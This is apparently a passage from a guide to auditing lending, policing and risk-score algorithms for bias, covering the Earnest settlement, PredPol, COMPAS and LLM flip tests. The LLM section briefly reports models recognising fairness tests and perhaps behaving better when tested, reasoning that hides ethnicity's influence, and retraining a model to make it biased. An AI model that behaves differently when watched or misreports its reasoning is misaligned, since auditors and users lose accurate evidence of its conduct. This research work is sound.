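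Missed payments are the wrong input to remove, although an auditor who looked only at the gap would choose them because removing them narrows it slightly more. Without them, the lender loses 14 per cent of its profit, and group B gains very little. The model refuses 120 fewer people in group B, but 110 of them go on to default. It still refuses 470 who would have repaid, almost as many as before.

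Retraining matters because, if the auditor only blanks out a column in the existing model, the remaining inputs keep the weights they had when the missing one balanced them, and the scores may make no sense. Inputs that record the same history have to be removed together. If the files also contain the age of each applicant's oldest account with the lender, the algorithm can shift weight to it, and removing years as a customer alone will change almost nothing. The auditor should also retrain the full model several times on different samples of the files. If the gap varies between 23 and 27 points with nothing removed, a one-point drop after removing an input is little evidence that the input contributes to the gap.

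Removing an input can also widen the gap. For example, a record of rent paid on time might be the main evidence in favour of group B applicants who have never had a loan. The accuracy column also depends on the recorded outcomes, so if the lender's default records are skewed against group B, an input that reproduces the skew will look useful.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a private student lender, which agreed to pay $2.5 million and change how it tests its models. The settlement document, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation, and no court has ruled on them.

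One allegation concerned the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of the average rate of loan defaults at a college. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans gave each applicant points based on their college's default rate, and applicants with more points got better interest rates. An applicant could therefore get a worse rate because other people who had attended the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. It did not publish the size of the difference.

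The other input was immigration status. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused anyone who did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence. It did this before they submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. The state alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or checked how certain inputs affected the scores. Under company policy, the compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the fair lending policy, but never did. Applicants had little chance of finding the problem themselves. When staff refused a loan by hand, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational inputs such as the default rate.

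An auditor reading a list of inputs would have had immediate reason to question the default rate, because it describes a college rather than an applicant. The flip test would not have detected the problem, assuming race was not an input. The removal test would have been easy because people at Earnest had chosen the model's inputs and weights by hand. An analyst could have dropped the default-rate points, recalculated past applicants' scores, and compared approvals and interest rates by estimated race, without retraining the model. No test of the model alone would have detected the immigration rule, because it removed people before the model scored them. An auditor would have needed the rulebook and the records of applicants whom Earnest rejected at that stage.

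The state's claim about the default rate relied partly on disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The 2026 federal rule change makes that argument harder to repeat, but the state also alleged a violation of its own consumer protection law.

### Police records in scores of individuals

Police forces have scored people using records that the police created. Until November 2019, Chicago's police department kept a Strategic Subject List, which scored people up to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The version the city published in 2017 used eight inputs. Two counted how often a person had been the victim of a shooting and of a serious assault. The others were arrests for violence, for drugs and for weapons, the person's age at the latest arrest, the trend in their recent criminal activity, and whether the police recorded them as belonging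 to a gang. Race was not an input, so a flip test on race would have found no effect.

These inputs depend on police activity to different degrees. A gunshot wound usually gets recorded wherever it happens, but officers make a drug arrest only if they are looking. Suppose two men each commit ten drug offences, and police make arrests for 10 per cent of such offences in the first man's district and 4 per cent in the second's. On average, the first man will have one arrest on his record and the second will have 0.4. Chicago's inspector general warned in 2020 that, through the scores, people may also have faced consequences for arrests that never led to a conviction.

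A suspect input may have little effect on the scores. Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur, who analysed the published scores for the *New York Times* in 2017, found that age had a large effect, while drug arrests and gang membership had almost none. Removing drug arrests would have changed little, so an auditor would have done better to start with arrests for violence and weapons. To judge how much accuracy would be lost by removing them, the auditor could compare how many people on the old and new lists were later shot. Counting victims is safer than counting later arrests, which also reflect police activity.

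### Language models as loan officers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are unusually easy to flip-test because they take an application as ordinary text, so an auditor can change a single word. Lenders do not normally use these models to decide loans, as Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge. The experiments are still informative because lenders are adopting the models for related work, and because a language model may react to a name or an address that a conventional scoring model would never receive.

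*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2024 experiment using 1,000 real mortgage applications. The researchers wrote six versions of each application, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning one of three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was equivalent to lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points, and it was larger for weak applications than for strong ones. When names rather than labels signalled race, the gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points. All eight models tested suggested higher rates for Black applicants, but not all showed an approval gap. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias closed its approval gap and cut its interest rate gap by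 about 60 per cent.

Later models gave different results. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models from 2025 on synthetic loan applications. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had an approval rate 6 percentage points higher for applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority than for those described as belonging to the majority. In one pair of applications, from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564, the model refused the "Caucasian" version and described the income as suspicious for a janitor, but approved the "African American" version and described the income as strong. When changing the ethnicity changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited ethnicity only 1.7 per cent of the time, so an auditor reading the explanations would have learned almost nothing about its influence. The study looked for unmentioned influences and filtered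 out those that models often cited, so the lack of a reported effect for another model does not mean that it treated the groups equally.

The direction of the gap has also changed in hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models and found that the gap reversed between model generations, with only one model favouring names associated with white applicants. A flip test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a lender has to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

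When names are the only signal, the gap has become hard to find in newer models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 12 loan files under 40 different names each, along with similar sets of job applications and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. That does not rule out small gaps. When the models ranked loan applicants, for example, the experiment was too imprecise to exclude a penalty as large as one reported in earlier work on charitable aid.

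The models' answers also suggest that they can identify such a test. When the researchers showed a model one file under several names and later asked what the request had been for, it described a fairness or bias test about 89 per cent of the time. A model might therefore behave better in the test than in use. To reduce this risk, the researchers hid the names among files of differing quality, which cut the figure to 2 per cent, and they still detected no racial gap. This result is more convincing than one from an ordinary name swap.

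The loan files came from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which also identifies a statistical mistake that can make a gap appear where none exists. The mistake is to compare the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same test. Six random numbers usually spread further apart than two, so the gap between groups looks about 2.25 times as large as the noise even when the model treats them identically.

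Equal decisions in a name test may not last if someone alters the model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name to Google's Gemma 3, which approved applicants with Black and white names at about the same rate. They then measured the average difference between the model's internal activity for the two groups of names, multiplied it by between 5 and 40, and added it back during processing. In some layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions they tried to change in one direction. This intervention is artificial, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary applicants. They could also make the model consistently biased by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its parameters, which is more relevant to a lender. A lender that adapts a model to its own files should therefore test it again afterwards.

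A name swap also leaves the neighbourhood unchanged. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) varied the neighbourhood in 8,373 real mortgage applications without stating the applicant's race. In one version, the home was in an area with a large minority population. In the other, it was in a mostly white area of the same city with a similar average income. Three of four small open models refused the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications, against 34.0 per cent when the same applicants' homes were in mostly white areas.

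The fourth model, Mistral 7B, refused almost equal shares of each group but gave different reasons. It listed "other" as a reason in 51.3 per cent of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York, compared with 7.7 per cent for the matched white areas. An applicant can do little with that reason, and a test of decisions alone would have missed the difference. Instructions to avoid bias worked less well than they had for GPT-4 Turbo. An explicit order to ignore the neighbourhood halved Llama's average gap, but a general request for fairness widened the gap for another model, Qwen2.5, from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

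These results probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompts gave the area's minority share as a number, which a lender would have no reason to supply, and left out credit scores, so the models had less other information to use. The four models were also much smaller than those lenders are likely to use. Still, the experiment shows how to extend a flip test beyond the protected attribute, by changing an input that usually varies with it.

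### Whether rules about inputs can secure fair outcomes

Law professor Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that regulators are wrong to rely on inspecting inputs. She uses a simulation of algorithmic loan pricing, based on mortgage data, to criticise three kinds of rule. A ban on protected attributes fails because other inputs can jointly reveal them. A ban on proxies is hard to delimit because so many inputs correlate with race to some degree. A list of approved inputs would favour traditional measures such as credit scores, and could exclude people whose creditworthiness shows up only in newer kinds of data. Gillis proposes that regulators instead run a lender's model on a set of borrowers and examine the prices it produces.

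An audit of a US online lending platform supports part of her argument. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019, which the platform had priced without using race or sex. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent, which suggests that the platform charged women too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent, less than those to any other racial group, which suggests that it charged them too little. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but US law forbids lenders to use them.

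The audit had to estimate race and sex from names and addresses, so its exact figures are uncertain. Its findings also complicate the case for using protected attributes, because more accurate prices are not always more equal. Correcting the model would have lowered prices for women but raised them for Black borrowers, who already had higher default rates.

The main reply to Gillis is that rules about inputs are clear and enforceable. A lender knows in advance whether it is complying, and an examiner can check by reading the model's list of inputs. Testing outcomes requires data on group membership, which most lenders lack, and somebody has to decide how large a gap is too large. There is also a moral objection to charging someone more because of their race, which holds even if the prices are accurate.

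This reply is persuasive about individual inputs, especially the protected attribute itself. It does not answer Gillis's central point, because the invented lender could obey every rule on inputs and still refuse 40 per cent of group B. But the outcome test she proposes can show that a model's prices are unequal without showing which input to change. The removal test helps here because it measures an input's effect on outcomes. The Earnest settlement combines the two approaches by banning the Cohort Default Rate and a college's rank as inputs and requiring the company to run fair lending tests on its models every year.

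## Testing whether the predicted outcome was itself recorded unfairly

The removal test relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, but they often are not. Police databases, for example, contain only the crimes that officers discover or that the public reports. If the records miss more of one group's offences than another's, a model that predicts arrests perfectly can still predict crime badly. Accuracy tests do not detect this target bias, because they compare the model's predictions with the same kind of records it learned from.

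### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a city has two groups, A and B, of 10,000 people each, and its crime figures could have come about in two ways. With uneven recording, 10 per cent of each group commit an offence in a year, but police record only half of the offenders in group A and all of those in group B. With full recording, 5 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B offend, and police record every offender.

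| | Uneven recording | Full recording |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders, group A | 1,000 | 500 |
| Offenders, group B | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded offenders, group A | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded offenders, group B | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model flags exactly the 1,500 recorded offenders. Measured against the records, its false negative rate is zero in both groups. That rate is correct if the records include every offender. But if they omit 500 of group A's 1,000 offenders and none of group B's, the model misses those 500, and its false negative rate is 50 per cent for group A and zero for group B.

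Adding more inputs does not help. If police never record an innocent person, then for people in group *g* with inputs *x*,

P(recorded | x, g) = P(offence | x, g) × P(recorded | offence, x, g)

The data show only the recorded rate of offending, which is the true rate multiplied by the share of offenders who are recorded. If police miss half of group A's offenders at random, the recorded rate is half the true rate for every combination of age, address and income in the group. The data would look the same if police missed no one and group A offended half as often, so an auditor can't distinguish the two cases by any calculation on the data alone. More records would only make the estimate of the recorded rate more precise.

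An auditor who has only the data can still calculate how uneven the recording would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Here the recorded rate is twice as high in group B, so group B offends more often only if police are less than twice as likely to record an offence by one of its members. The auditor needs evidence from outside the dataset to determine whether they are.

### How patrols produce their own evidence

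Skewed records can become more skewed when a model's predictions decide where police look next. PredPol, one of the first and reportedly the most widely used of the US programs that predict where crime will happen, adapted a formula for earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its predicted crime rate for area *r* at time *t* as

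λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each crime is expected to trigger θ more, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, one burglary would add 0.02 expected burglaries a day at first and about 0.01 a day a week later. The formula has no term for patrols, so an area where police looked harder is indistinguishable from an area with more crime.

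Ensign and colleagues studied the consequences with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Its colour decides where the officer goes.
2. If the officer sees a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.
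3. Draw again the next day from the new mixture.

Suppose first that the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates. The share of red balls then settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share of red will most likely be between 50 and 70 per cent. Police may therefore keep sending about 60 per cent of patrols to A because of an imbalance in the original records, and never learn that the crime rates are equal.

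If the crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually fills with one colour. Suppose an officer has a 10 per cent chance of seeing a crime on a visit to A and an 11 per cent chance in B. When half the balls are black, B supplies 52.4 per cent of new balls, which is its correct share of patrols. But the extra black balls send more patrols to B. When 60 per cent of the balls are black, B supplies 62.3 per cent of new ones, and at 90 per cent it supplies 90.8. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the balls already in the urn, so the urn moves towards sending every patrol to B.

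That result describes the very long run. If the urn started with 500 balls of each colour, only about 56 per cent of the balls would be B's after 10,000 more recorded crimes. Programs that discard old records can drift faster, because recent patrols make up more of their data. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. They used estimates of drug crime in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving nearly all of them.

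Calls from the public weaken the loop because residents can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the busier Oakland area receives about 60 per cent of patrols under the urn formula, close to the correct figure. This assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. The loop is therefore a much greater danger when predicting drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, than when predicting car theft, which owners usually report.

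Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that works without changing the prediction software. Suppose two areas have equal crime. An officer spends 900 days in the first and finds 90 crimes, and spends 100 days in the second and finds 10. The police then discard 90 per cent of the discoveries from the first area and 10 per cent from the second, which leaves nine from each. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this kept the predictions near the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. To use the correction, a force has to log where its officers went and whether each incident came from a patrol or a caller. The correction fails if officers in one area search more people per hour, because it adjusts only for the number of visits.

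### Oakland and the PredPol predictions

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which tested what PredPol's published algorithm would do with the city's drug-crime records. No complete list of drug crimes exists, so Lum and Isaac estimated drug use from a national health survey and applied the estimates to a simulated population that matched Oakland's. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as in areas outside them, but estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.

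The algorithm, run on the records for each day of 2011, would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted areas and those for other areas kept growing.

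Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. It adds that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong. This defends the second simulation well but the first only partly, because estimates from a national survey would miss a neighbourhood where people use more drugs than similar people elsewhere. Some of the evenness in the map therefore comes from the method, but that can't easily explain a 200-fold difference.

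Another objection was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. The researchers had chosen drug crime because a survey of it existed. Their study is therefore strong evidence that Oakland's drug records were skewed and weaker evidence about a program that mainly forecasts crimes reported by victims.

Evidence on actual predictions came five years later, after the news site Gizmodo found millions of them on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions made for 38 US police agencies between 2018 and 2021 and compared them with census data. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. The company said its software used no data on race.

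These figures show a disparity but not its cause. The software would have produced the same pattern if the targeted neighbourhoods had more crime or if police had recorded more of their crime, and The Markup had no independent measure of crime to distinguish these explanations. It found that the targeting mirrored existing arrest patterns, but it could not show a feedback loop. Nearly every department refused to disclose how officers had responded to predictions, and in the 11 that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

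According to The Markup, PredPol's founders reported that arrests of people of colour in Los Angeles were about as common when software chose the hotspots as when human analysts did. That comparison can't rule out target bias, because the software and the analysts may have relied on the same records. In a later study, researchers led by one of the founders estimated that the software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. They found a way to reduce the difference with some loss of accuracy, but the company did not adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The researchers could measure accuracy only against recorded crime, so the true loss is uncertain. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

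### Crime mapping in Britain

Police in Britain are expanding their use of such tools. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used software to predict crime, and argued that these tools repeat the racial bias in police records and do not reduce crime. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces use a "wide range of data" and defended hotspot policing (National Technology News, *UK police accused of using ‘racist’ prediction tools*).

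Earlier research partly supports the reply. The Markup notes that researchers found earlier hotspot policing in New York reduced crime without necessarily moving it elsewhere. But patrols can reduce crime where they go even if they were sent there because of skewed records, while other places with as much crime get no patrols. Using a wide range of data corrects the skew only if some of the data do not depend on police activity.

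In April 2026 the UK government announced that the Home Office had given police forces a map of knife-crime hotspots precise to 0.1 square kilometres. More than £26 million will pay for extra policing in the 27 force areas that account for 90 per cent of knife crime in England and Wales. Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype* reported that a broader crime map, combining data from police, councils and social services, is due to operate across England and Wales by 2030. In its petition *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the campaign group Liberty calls for mandatory independent testing before police use any such system.

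An auditor of the knife-crime map would first need to know which offences it counts. Police usually find knives by searching people, so a map that counts possession as well as stabbings will partly show where officers search. The extra patrols now planned would strengthen that effect.

### A second measure of the outcome

An auditor testing for target bias needs evidence about the outcome from a source other than the people who originally recorded it. For crimes with a victim, the usual source is a survey in which people report what happened to them and whether they told the police.

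Suppose police recorded 300 burglaries in one district and 450 in another. In a survey, 50 per cent of burglary victims in the first district and 75 per cent in the second said they had reported the crime. If police recorded every report, each district had about 600 burglaries, and a model trained on police records would wrongly rank the second as more dangerous.

Finding enough victims is difficult. If 2 per cent of households suffer a burglary in a year, a survey of 2,000 households in the first district would find about 40 victims. If 20 of them had reported the crime, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent, so the true number of burglaries could be anywhere from about 460 to 860. National victim surveys include far too few people in any one neighbourhood to give even this much precision. Lum and Isaac make the same point and, for this reason,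 had to model drug use in Oakland instead of measuring it.

Drug use and weapon carrying have no victim to interview, so researchers ask people about their own behaviour, and some will lie. If the same share of drug users in each group conceals their use, the comparison between groups is still valid. But if one group has more reason to fear the police, the survey will understate that group's drug use relative to the other's. Lum and Isaac argue that people have much less reason to hide drug use from health researchers than from officers who can arrest them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the remaining concealment is equal across groups.

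Hospital records are a useful check on police figures for shootings and stabbings, because doctors and police miss different people. Two sources with the same fault will agree and still be wrong. Convictions, for example, are a poor check on arrests, since nobody is convicted of an offence that the police never noticed.

### Re-examining a sample of cases

When the original evidence still exists, an auditor can have reviewers reassess a random sample of cases without telling them the group or the recorded outcome. The invented lender marked late loans in group B as defaulted at once but telephoned late payers in group A first. Suppose reviewers check the payment histories of 100 recorded defaulters from each group and find that 25 in group B and 2 in group A had paid in full a month late. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with samples this small. The true share of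 wrong records among group B's 400 recorded defaults is probably between 17 and 34 per cent, or about 70 to 140 loans.

The reviewers should also sample loans marked as repaid, in case staff overlooked real defaults in group A. They can do this because the lender has a payment history for every borrower, whereas police have no file on an offence they never discovered. Re-examining arrests can reveal that officers arrested innocent people, but it would find no errors in the city with uneven recording, where every arrest was correct but police missed 500 offenders.

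A re-examined sample can also help to correct the model. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, describe a method in which developers state how often each kind of recording error occurs in each group. The software then trains a model whose predictions match the records once it has added those errors. If *h*(*x*) is the true probability of the outcome, *m* the share of real outcomes that the records miss and *f* the share of non-outcomes recorded wrongly, then the recorded probability is

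(1 − m) × h(x) + f × (1 − h(x))

If the recorded rate is 5 per cent and there are no false records, the true rate is 10 per cent when *m* is 0.5 and 5 per cent when *m* is 0. Both values fit the records equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore do not estimate the error rates and the model together, because there is no unique best answer. Developers have to take the error rates from knowledge of the field or from a small sample with both recorded and true outcomes. If those rates are wrong, the correction can introduce a new bias.

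### Comparing several targets

Sometimes an organisation already has data on a better target than the one its model predicts. The best-known case is a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The hospitals wanted to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it.

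The program did well when tested on its own target, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The researchers also had diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare the scores with patients' health. The program automatically put patients forward for extra care above a certain score. At that score, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above it, and would have made up 46.5 per cent if the program had treated equally ill patients alike.

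The researchers then trained new models on the same patients to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The inputs and the training method stayed the same, so the choice of target caused the difference.

Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of health. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count of chronic conditions may understate Black patients' needs. If it does, the program's bias was larger than the study found.

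The invented lender could compare targets in the same way. With "marked as defaulted" as the target, group B's base rate is 20 per cent and group A's is 10. If the re-examined sample is typical, using "still unpaid after 90 days" instead would lower group B's rate to about 15 per cent and leave group A's almost unchanged. To choose between the targets, the lender has to ask which outcome costs it money and whether its staff's conduct can alter the record. Comparing the models' accuracy can't settle the choice, because each model would be judged against its own target. Police forces have a similar choice between arrests, calls from the public and hospital admissions, though none of these covers all crime.

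### Searching the data for suspect records

Outside evidence is expensive to collect, so researchers have developed ways to find wrong outcomes within the training data. One method uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's error on one case would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. A training example that increases errors on other cases may have been recorded with the wrong outcome.

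In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (2026), Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli tested this method on about 11,800 images of handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling a fifth of the nines as fours. At one cut-off, it flagged almost 90 per cent of the wrong labels and only 0.4 per cent of the correct ones. A reviewer would have had to check about 1,100 images, nearly all of them mislabelled.

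The method worked much less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers had relabelled a fifth of the patients with fluid around the lungs as healthy. Wrongly labelled images still tended to have higher influence scores, but their scores overlapped heavily with those of correctly labelled images. For one misdiagnosed patient, only three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. Both experiments measured harm on test images whose labels the researchers had not changed. An auditor of arrest data rarely has such a test set, because the test cases usually come from the same police force as the training data.

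Another approach, *confident learning*, works without a clean test set. The auditor trains a model on four-fifths of the data, predicts the outcomes in the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. A record is suspect if the model confidently predicts an outcome other than the one recorded. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, adapted this to outlines drawn on photographs of faces. When they shrank half of the women's outlines and left the men's unchanged, the suspect share rose from 3.1 to 15.0 per cent for women and stayed at about 3 per cent for men.

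Their experiment also shows that an ordinary accuracy test can mislead. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the accuracy gap between men and women, measured against the original outlines, rose from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points. Measured against the altered outlines, it fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, so a developer who had only the altered data would have concluded that the model was getting fairer.

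Confident learning misses more errors when they affect almost everyone in a group, because the model learns the error as the normal pattern. It can also flag correct labels as errors when the cases are difficult. On photographs of skin lesions, the share flagged as suspect was 27.2 per cent for darker skin and 13.9 per cent for lighter skin before the researchers had altered the data. The original outlines may have been worse for darker skin, or the lesions may have been harder to outline.

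Both methods work best when the correct answer is visible in the inputs, as it is in a picture of a nine. A person's age, address and income do not show whether they committed an offence last year. In the city with uneven recording, a model trained on the records would give most people in group A a low probability of offending, including the 500 offenders whom police missed. Its prediction for them would agree with the false record, so confident learning would not mark them as suspect. A wrongly recorded loan default may conflict with the payment history, so a list of suspect records can help reviewers decide which loan files to check first. They should also check a random sample, because the list leaves out any error the model has learned to reproduce.

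## Comparing error rates between groups in credit and criminal risk scores

An auditor with reliable enough outcome data can compare a risk score's error rates between groups by simple division. Choosing which type of error to compare, finding enough people in each group, and accounting for people whose outcomes nobody observed are harder.

### The procedure

1. Choose the error that does the harm. A defendant whom a score wrongly flags may wait in jail for trial, so a court should start with false positives. A hospital that uses a score to offer extra care should start with false negatives, because the patients it misses get no help.
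2. Use the threshold that the organisation uses. Error rates at any other threshold describe a system that nobody runs.
3. Calculate the rate separately for each group.
4. Add a margin of error. For a rate *r* measured on *n* people, the 95 per cent margin is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n). The invented lender's false positive rate for group B was 30 per cent among 1,600 people who repaid, which gives a margin of about 2 percentage points.
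5. Repeat the comparison for combined groups, such as young Black men, because a model can treat Black people and young people acceptably on average and still treat young Black men badly.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns COMPAS, which the company Northpointe (now equivant) sold to US courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and Broward County in Florida used it when deciding whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and matched those scored before trial to court records by name and date of birth. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a flag. (An arrest is a flawed record of a crime, which affects every figure below.)

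| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. The gap is 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance does not explain it. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

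Northpointe analysed the same data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. Its argument uses the last row of the table, which shows *precision*, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Precision was about the same for both groups, although flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged white ones. A judge could therefore read a flag as roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

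Both sides' figures were correct. The 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants make up 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, which is ProPublica's measure, and 37 per cent of the Black defendants who were flagged, which is Northpointe's. Northpointe's measure is 41 per cent for white defendants. ProPublica's measure matters to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, while Northpointe's matters to a judge who wants to know the chance that a defendant's flag is wrong.

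Critics also attacked ProPublica's method, with less effect. Some thought a threshold of 4 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rates were 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some reoffenders it had followed for less than two years while dropping non-reoffenders followed for similarly short periods. This raised the reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent and distorted precision, but it barely changed the false positive rate, because that rate counts only people who did not reoffend.

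Differences in criminal history explain part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### Why the measures conflict

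Chouldechova also showed that the two sides were asking for things that no realistic tool could deliver together. Suppose a group of *N* people has base rate *p*. The tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of the *pN* people who will reoffend, where FNR is the false negative rate, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags. If PPV is its precision, then for every PPV correct flags there are (1 − PPV) wrong ones. Multiplying the correct flags by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

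FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

For example, suppose a tool has a precision of 60 per cent and detects 70 per cent of reoffenders in both groups. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50 per cent, it correctly flags 350 of the 500 who will reoffend. Those 350 must be 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 233 of the 500 who will not, a false positive rate of 47 per cent. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30 per cent, it correctly flags 210 of 300 and wrongly flags 140 of 700, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. The false positive rates differ by 27 percentage points, even though the tool has the same precision and detection rate in both groups.

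An auditor can use the formula to judge how large a gap to expect. If COMPAS had had the same precision and detection rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, Black defendants' base rate of 51 per cent would have raised their false positive rate to about 38 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for white defendants. The actual rate was 45 per cent, mainly because the tool flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

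Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30 per cent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
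- *Balance for the positive class*: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

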